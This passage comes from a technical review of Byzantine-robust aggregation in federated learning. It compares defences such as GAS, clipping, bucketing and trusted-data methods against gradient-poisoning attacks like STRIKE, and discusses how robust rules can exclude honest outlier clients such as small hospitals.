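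The server could change the score by keeping a separate reference for each block but adding up the squares of the distances. The square root of that sum is the ordinary distance from the joined references, so the largest single-coordinate shift is again about R. The base rule would still benefit from shorter vectors. The server would lose the extra penalty on evenly spread deviations, but with 1,000 random blocks that penalty is small against an attack like LIE. This change adds almost no computation, but neither paper tested it.

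A stricter server could shorten each accepted client's deviation from the reference to at most R/√p in every block. With 1,000 blocks, one attacker could then shift a coordinate by no more than 50 standard deviations. Ten attackers could move the update by about 12 standard deviations, a thousandth of the shift GAS permits.

Rejecting a client for one unusual block would be too strict. If an honest client exceeds the limit in 0.1% of blocks, and the blocks are independent, it has a 63% chance of exceeding it at least once in 1,000 blocks. Shortening the unusual block's sub-vector, or leaving out only that block, avoids this problem. On non-IID data, however, the limit also reduces genuine differences between clients.

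LASA, the layer-by-layer filter by Xu and colleagues, is the closest tested example of leaving out only the unusual part of a gradient. Against a hybrid attack that strongly changed 5% of coordinates, it kept 85.0% accuracy on IID data and 70.3% on non-IID data. Under nearly the same attack settings, GAS kept about 70% on IID data and 10% on non-IID data.

Özfatura and colleagues then adapted the attack to LASA by giving each layer of the false gradient a normal length and a plausible pattern of signs. Accuracy fell to 55.0% on IID data and 10.8% on non-IID data. Xu and colleagues had varied the share of malicious clients from 5% to 30%, but only with existing attacks. A limit on each block stops very large changes, but attackers who know the limit can still do serious damage within it.

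**Clipping each coordinate.** Özfatura and colleagues also tried a gentler method related to the trimmed mean. In each coordinate, the server finds the range of values left after removing the f largest and f smallest, and moves any value outside this range to the nearer end. It then runs Multi-Krum on the adjusted gradients.

On non-IID data, this method raised accuracy under the hybrid attack from 9.8% to 64.8%. But it lowered accuracy from 87% to 45% under Min-Max and from 50% to 30% under LIE, so it isn't a general improvement.

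This clipping would be very effective against a single enormous value. In the example with 50 clients, the clipped value could be no larger than the largest honest one, which is about 2.2 standard deviations from the average if the noise is Gaussian. The ten attackers could then move the update by only about half a standard deviation. Combining this clipping with GAS is an obvious next experiment.

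If the base rule is sound, concatenating its outputs for each block to form the update stops an attacker from getting through by changing only a few coordinates, because the server no longer adds up scores across blocks.

But concatenation loses the averaging of whole gradients that helped GAS against the hybrid attack. The coordinate-wise median, whose output is the same with or without concatenation, reached only 35.7% accuracy under the more even version of that attack on IID data, while GAS reached between 52% and 60%.

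The server could use GAS to choose clients and then take a trimmed mean of their gradients. With ten attackers among 40 accepted clients, removing the ten largest and ten smallest values in each coordinate would eliminate any enormous shift, but it would leave only 20 values. Attackers who sent values close to the middle could supply ten of those 20, twice their share without trimming.

Something similar happened to Bulyan, which also selects gradients before trimming them. Under the hybrid attack on IID data, most of the false values passed both stages and made up 70% of the values in the final average, although only 20% of the clients were malicious.

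## What happens when honest clients differ from one another?

When honest clients' gradients already differ from one another, attackers can do harm without sending extreme values. Most robust aggregation rules favor gradients that lie close together, on the assumption that these come from honest clients. On non-IID data, the densest group of gradients can come entirely from honest clients and still produce a poor model update, because the clients outside it hold data that the group lacks.

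### Gradient skew

*Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (2025) calls this problem gradient skew. Many honest gradients form a dense group away from the honest average. A minority of honest clients with distant gradients pulls the average out of the group, much as a few very high incomes pull a country's mean income above what most people earn.

The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST without attackers, then mapped the gradients from six random rounds of each run onto two dimensions. The densest group of gradients lay to one side of the average. The evidence for this skew is only visual, since the paper doesn't measure it, and the mapping method distorts the average's position. The damage done by an attack that exploits the skew is more convincing evidence.

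### The STRIKE attack

The attackers in STRIKE see the honest gradients but don't need to know the server's aggregation rule. They work in two stages:

1. **Find the group.** They compute the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients. In a skewed distribution, the median usually lies on the same side of the mean as the densest region, so the direction from mean to median should point towards the group. The attackers select the n − 2f honest gradients that lie farthest in this direction.

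2. **Join it.** They all send the same vector,

   b = c + α · sign(c − ḡ) · σ

   where c is the group's mean, ḡ the honest average and σ the group's standard deviation in each coordinate. The shift moves every coordinate farther from the honest average. The attackers make α as large as they can while keeping b no farther from any group member than the two most distant members are from each other.

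Together, the group and the attackers number n − f, exactly as many clients as the server expects to be honest. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, 30 honest clients and the 10 attackers form the apparent majority, and the other 10 honest clients look like the attackers. (The paper's pseudocode selects n − f gradients in the first stage, which would be all the honest ones. The n − 2f in its text is evidently what the researchers meant.)

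They compared STRIKE with bit flip, LIE, IPM, Min-Max, Min-Sum and the mimic attack, with 20% of clients Byzantine. Each cell shows test accuracy in per cent, first under the most damaging of those six attacks and then under STRIKE:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6 / 42.9 | 52.7 / 27.2 | 62.1 / 22.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2 / 48.3 | 51.4 / 43.0 | 58.4 / 55.2 |
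| Geometric median | 53.6 / 52.9 | 59.7 / 43.3 | 66.2 / 39.4 |
| Aksel, a fast rule from 2021 | 46.7 / 38.3 | 54.1 / 38.1 | 34.2 / 16.6 |
| Centered clipping | 51.0 / 50.7 | 11.4 / 8.3 | 72.1 / 18.9 |
| DnC | 60.8 / 59.2 | 59.8 / 53.4 | 75.4 / 17.6 |
| RBTM | 46.8 / 44.8 | 55.3 / 38.8 | 53.4 / 39.3 |

STRIKE did the most damage in all 21 cases, but on CIFAR-10 its lead was under two points for five of the seven defences. These small leads are weak evidence that STRIKE is the stronger attack, because the researchers tried eight strengths of STRIKE and reported the most damaging, while they fixed the strength of attacks such as LIE. This difference in tuning is much less likely to explain the large drops on FEMNIST and ImageNet-12. The figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, as in the 2023 experiments on GAS.

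In further tests against DnC on ImageNet-12, STRIKE remained the strongest attack when 10% to 40% of clients were Byzantine and when the total number of clients ranged from 10 to 90. Its lead shrank as the data became more even, which is consistent with STRIKE exploiting skew.

### Would GAS resist it?

The researchers did not test GAS against STRIKE, but GAS's definition suggests it would be vulnerable. GAS accepts exactly n − f clients, so if the attackers and the honest clients in the group get the lowest scores, the server accepts every attacker and rejects f honest clients.

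Suppose 30 honest clients send numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, ten honest clients with unusual data send 4, and ten attackers send −1. The honest average is 1. The median of all 50 values is about 0, so the attackers are at distance 1 from it and the unusual clients are at distance 4. GAS rejects the unusual clients and averages the rest, which gives an update of −0.25, with the wrong sign. The plain average of all 50 values would have been 0.6.

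In general, if o is the mean of the rejected honest gradients, the error of the update is f/(n − f) · (b − o). STRIKE's second stage tries to maximise the length of this vector. Its designers assumed that a fooled server would output roughly the mean of the group's and the attackers' gradients, and GAS outputs exactly that. Even if the attackers send the group's mean unshifted, the update moves all the way from the honest average to the group's mean.

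Cutting the gradient into random blocks probably changes little. If the skew affects many coordinates, every block contains a smaller copy of the same pattern. The reference falls inside the group in each block, and the honest outliers' large distances add up across blocks. The GAS score penalises evenly spread shifts like STRIKE's most, but with 1,000 random blocks the extra penalty is tiny. If the group's gradients differ only by independent noise of equal size, the limit on α is about 1, so the attackers are about as far from the group's centre as an ordinary member is.

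Splitting could help if different clients were outliers in different blocks, because their total scores would be similar. This seems more likely when blocks follow layer boundaries than when they are chosen at random. The STRIKE paper cites earlier work that found clients' gradients differ mainly in the layers that make the final prediction. A server that aggregates each layer separately might therefore confine most of the error to those layers, but it could still choose the wrong group there.

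The results for other rules aren't enough to predict how much accuracy GAS would lose under STRIKE. Multi-Krum and DnC also average about n − f whole gradients, and both did badly on FEMNIST, but DnC was the most accurate of the seven rules on ImageNet-12. GAS already loses accuracy on more uneven data under LIE, which doesn't use skew, so the lack of a test against STRIKE is an obvious gap in the evidence.

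### Who gets left out

Honest outliers are often the only clients with a certain kind of example. In the MNIST experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, they were the clients with rare digits, and in FEMNIST they may be people with unusual handwriting. If the server excludes them, the model never learns from their data and keeps making large errors on it. Their gradients then stay large, and the server is likely to reject them again.

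Hospitals offer a more concrete example. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust rules on three medical datasets divided among the institutions that collected them. One contains images of skin lesions from six centres, of which centre 0 holds 53% of the images and centre 5 only 2%. The table shows results with all six centres honest and a server that allows for one attacker. Accuracy is balanced, meaning that each type of lesion counts equally. An influence of 1 means that a centre has an equal say:

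| Rule | Accuracy overall | Accuracy at the worst-served centre | Centre with least influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 43.8% | all equal |
| Centered clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% | centre 0 (0.83) |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% | centre 3 (0.00) |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% | centre 0 (0.63) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3% | 37.1% | centre 0 (0.48) |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 37.8% | centre 0 (0.43) |
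| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% | centre 0 (0.00) |

Multi-Krum is the closest of these rules to GAS, because it averages n − f whole gradients. It lost only 1.6 points overall, but it lost 7 points at the worst-served centre and excluded centre 3 completely. A GAS server with the same settings would also reject one of the six centres in every round, and if it always rejected the same one, the model would never learn from that centre's patients.

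An institution's influence depended on how far its gradients lay from the others', rather than on its size. In a heart-disease dataset with four hospitals, the median, the geometric median and centered clipping gave the least influence to the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. On the skin images, the same rules gave the least influence to the largest centre.

Weighting clients by their number of examples protects large institutions but creates a new risk if one of them attacks. Since centre 0 has more than half the images, the weighted median always returns its gradient. The weighted median lost 25 points more when centre 0 attacked than when centre 0 was absent.

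Malkani also repeated each run without the attacking institution, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When centre 0 attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points because centre 0's honest data were missing and 3.8 because of the false gradients. With Multi-Krum, accuracy was 2 points higher with the false gradients than in the run without centre 0. The server could reject only one centre, so when it rejected the attacker, it had to accept centre 3.

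These experiments trained only simple linear models, using fixed image features for the skin lesions, and did not include GAS or STRIKE. But they show that a robust rule can reduce accuracy mainly for one client, and that this loss is not visible in the average accuracy.

### A limit that no aggregation rule escapes

A server that receives only gradients can't always distinguish an unusual honest client from an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on the error of any training method.

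A small example shows why the bound exists. Each of 50 clients holds one number, and the model is a single number w that should be as close as possible to the honest clients' numbers in mean square. Forty clients behave as if they hold 0, and ten as if they hold 8. There may be ten attackers, and two explanations fit everything the server sees:

- The ten clients with 8 are attackers, and the best w is 0.
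- The ten clients with 8 are honest, and ten of the clients with 0 are attackers. The honest clients are then thirty with 0 and ten with 8, so the best w is 2.

Any w the server chooses is wrong by at least 1 in one of these cases. More rounds don't help, because the clients can keep behaving the same way. Cutting the gradient into blocks doesn't help either.

In the second case, the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean, G², is 12. In at least one of the two cases, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss at the server's answer is at least 1, which equals G²/12. In general, no method can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times (f/n) · G². This limit grows with both the share of attackers, f/n, and the differences between honest clients, and it is zero if there are no attackers or if the honest clients agree.

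Allouah and colleagues proved that a good base rule with nearest-neighbour mixing reaches this limit, up to a constant factor. This doesn't guarantee an accurate model, because G² can be large. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) warns that it may be large enough in practice to make the bound uninformative. The paper instead lets the permitted difference between clients grow with the length of the overall gradient, which gives bounds that match experiments better.

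Models large enough to fit every honest client's data at once are an exception. Near the end of training, all honest gradients approach zero, which makes it harder for attackers to hide. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the exact optimum in this case if the average squared difference between clients is at most B² times the squared length of the overall gradient, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With a Byzantine share of 20% and c = 1, clients could differ by only about 29% of the overall gradient's length, which would rule out strongly non-IID data.

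### Momentum and mixing

Momentum removes much of the sampling noise but not the differences between clients' data, because a client with unusual data still sends an unusual average. Less noise may even make the dense group easier for attackers to find.

Bucketing deals with the differences more directly. In the MNIST experiment without attackers, groups of two raised accuracy on non-IID data from 80.4% to 95.6% for the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum's reached only 53.2%, up from 37.3%.

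On ImageNet-12, STRIKE was still the strongest attack against bucketing with groups of two when the base rule was Multi-Krum, the geometric median or Aksel. When it was DnC, the coordinate-wise median or RBTM, Min-Sum did damage comparable to STRIKE's. Bucketing also needs enough clients. Malkani notes that it can't work with four hospitals and one attacker, because groups of two leave only two averages and the attacker corrupts one of them.

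Nearest-neighbour mixing did worse against STRIKE. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-12 in per cent:

| Base rule | STRIKE, no mixing | STRIKE, with mixing | Bit flip, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.0 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| Geometric median | 43.3 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| DnC | 53.4 | 38.9 | 53.7 |

Mixing lowered accuracy under STRIKE for all three rules, probably because it averages over n − f neighbours, which is exactly the size of the group and the attackers combined. If these 40 vectors are closer to each other than to any others, mixing replaces each of them with their average. Either median then returns that average exactly, because the honest outliers are only 10 of the 50 inputs.

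Another possibility is to ignore distant gradients instead of shortening them. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centered clipping can be biased when client data differ a lot and there are many attackers, because a shortened outlier still affects the result. It instead uses a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance, so gradients past that distance have no effect. This should work well against distant attackers, but STRIKE's attackers are inside the group, and honest outliers could lose the influence that clipping leaves them.

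### Sharing only part of the model

The lower bound applies when all clients use a single model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by letting each client keep its own final layer. The server robustly aggregates only the shared layers, which turn the input into features. The error bound contains no permanent term for differences between clients, because honest gradients for the shared layers become more similar as the features improve.

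This relies on one set of features suiting all honest clients. That assumption seems reasonable when clients use different labels for similar images, but less so when the images themselves differ, as they may between hospitals with different equipment. The clients also end up with different models, so a new client has to train its own final layer before it can use the features.

### A small trusted dataset

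A server with some clean data of its own can do things that no rule based on gradients alone can. In the example with 0 and 8, a few numbers drawn at random from the honest clients would help it decide whether 8 is genuine. Trusted data can also make an honest majority unnecessary. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only an honest server and one honest client, and the server doesn't have to know the number of attackers.

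A more recent method also addresses the dimension problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use the trusted data only where the clients disagree most. (This is a different group from the designers of GAS.) In each round the server does the following:

1. It discards extremely long gradients.
2. It finds the few directions in which the remaining gradients vary most.
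3. If the variation there is too large to be ordinary noise, it removes some clients at random, favouring those farthest out in these directions, and repeats step 2.
4. It takes the update from its own clean gradient in the high-variance directions and from the average of the remaining clients in all others.

Write h for the honest share of clients, N for the number of clean examples, m for the number of examples per client, and σ for a limit on the noise of a single example in any direction. If the attackers control a random selection of clients, the typical error is of order

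(σ/√h) · (1/√N + 1/√m)

The dimension d doesn't appear, whereas earlier methods with trusted data had an extra factor of √d. The method also tolerates a Byzantine majority, though the error grows as h falls.

The guarantee requires the number of clients to be at least proportional to d/h. If we ignore the constant factor, training AlexNet with 20% honest clients would require about 12 million clients. The server also has to repeat the search for high-variance directions after each removal, and the guarantee holds only if the attackers don't know the clean data.

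Liu, Huang and colleagues ran small experiments with 500 clients and 50 clean examples, in which either 20% or 80% of clients were Byzantine. On linear regression with 80% Byzantine clients, their method did about as well as earlier methods when the model had 20 parameters and clearly better when it had 100. On MNIST, it trained a network with about 25,000 parameters and generally did better than the alternatives, although 500 clients are far fewer than the theory requires. The experiments tested only two attacks, random noise and reversed gradients.

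The experiments used only IID data, so we don't know how the method handles honest clients who differ. It might do well against STRIKE, because the gap between the dense group and the honest outliers should produce a high-variance direction, where the server would use its own data. But those data would have to represent the outliers. The server's fifty examples include only about five per digit and could easily miss an unusual style of handwriting. To include that style, the server would need examples from the clients who have it, but federated learning is meant to let clients keep their data private.
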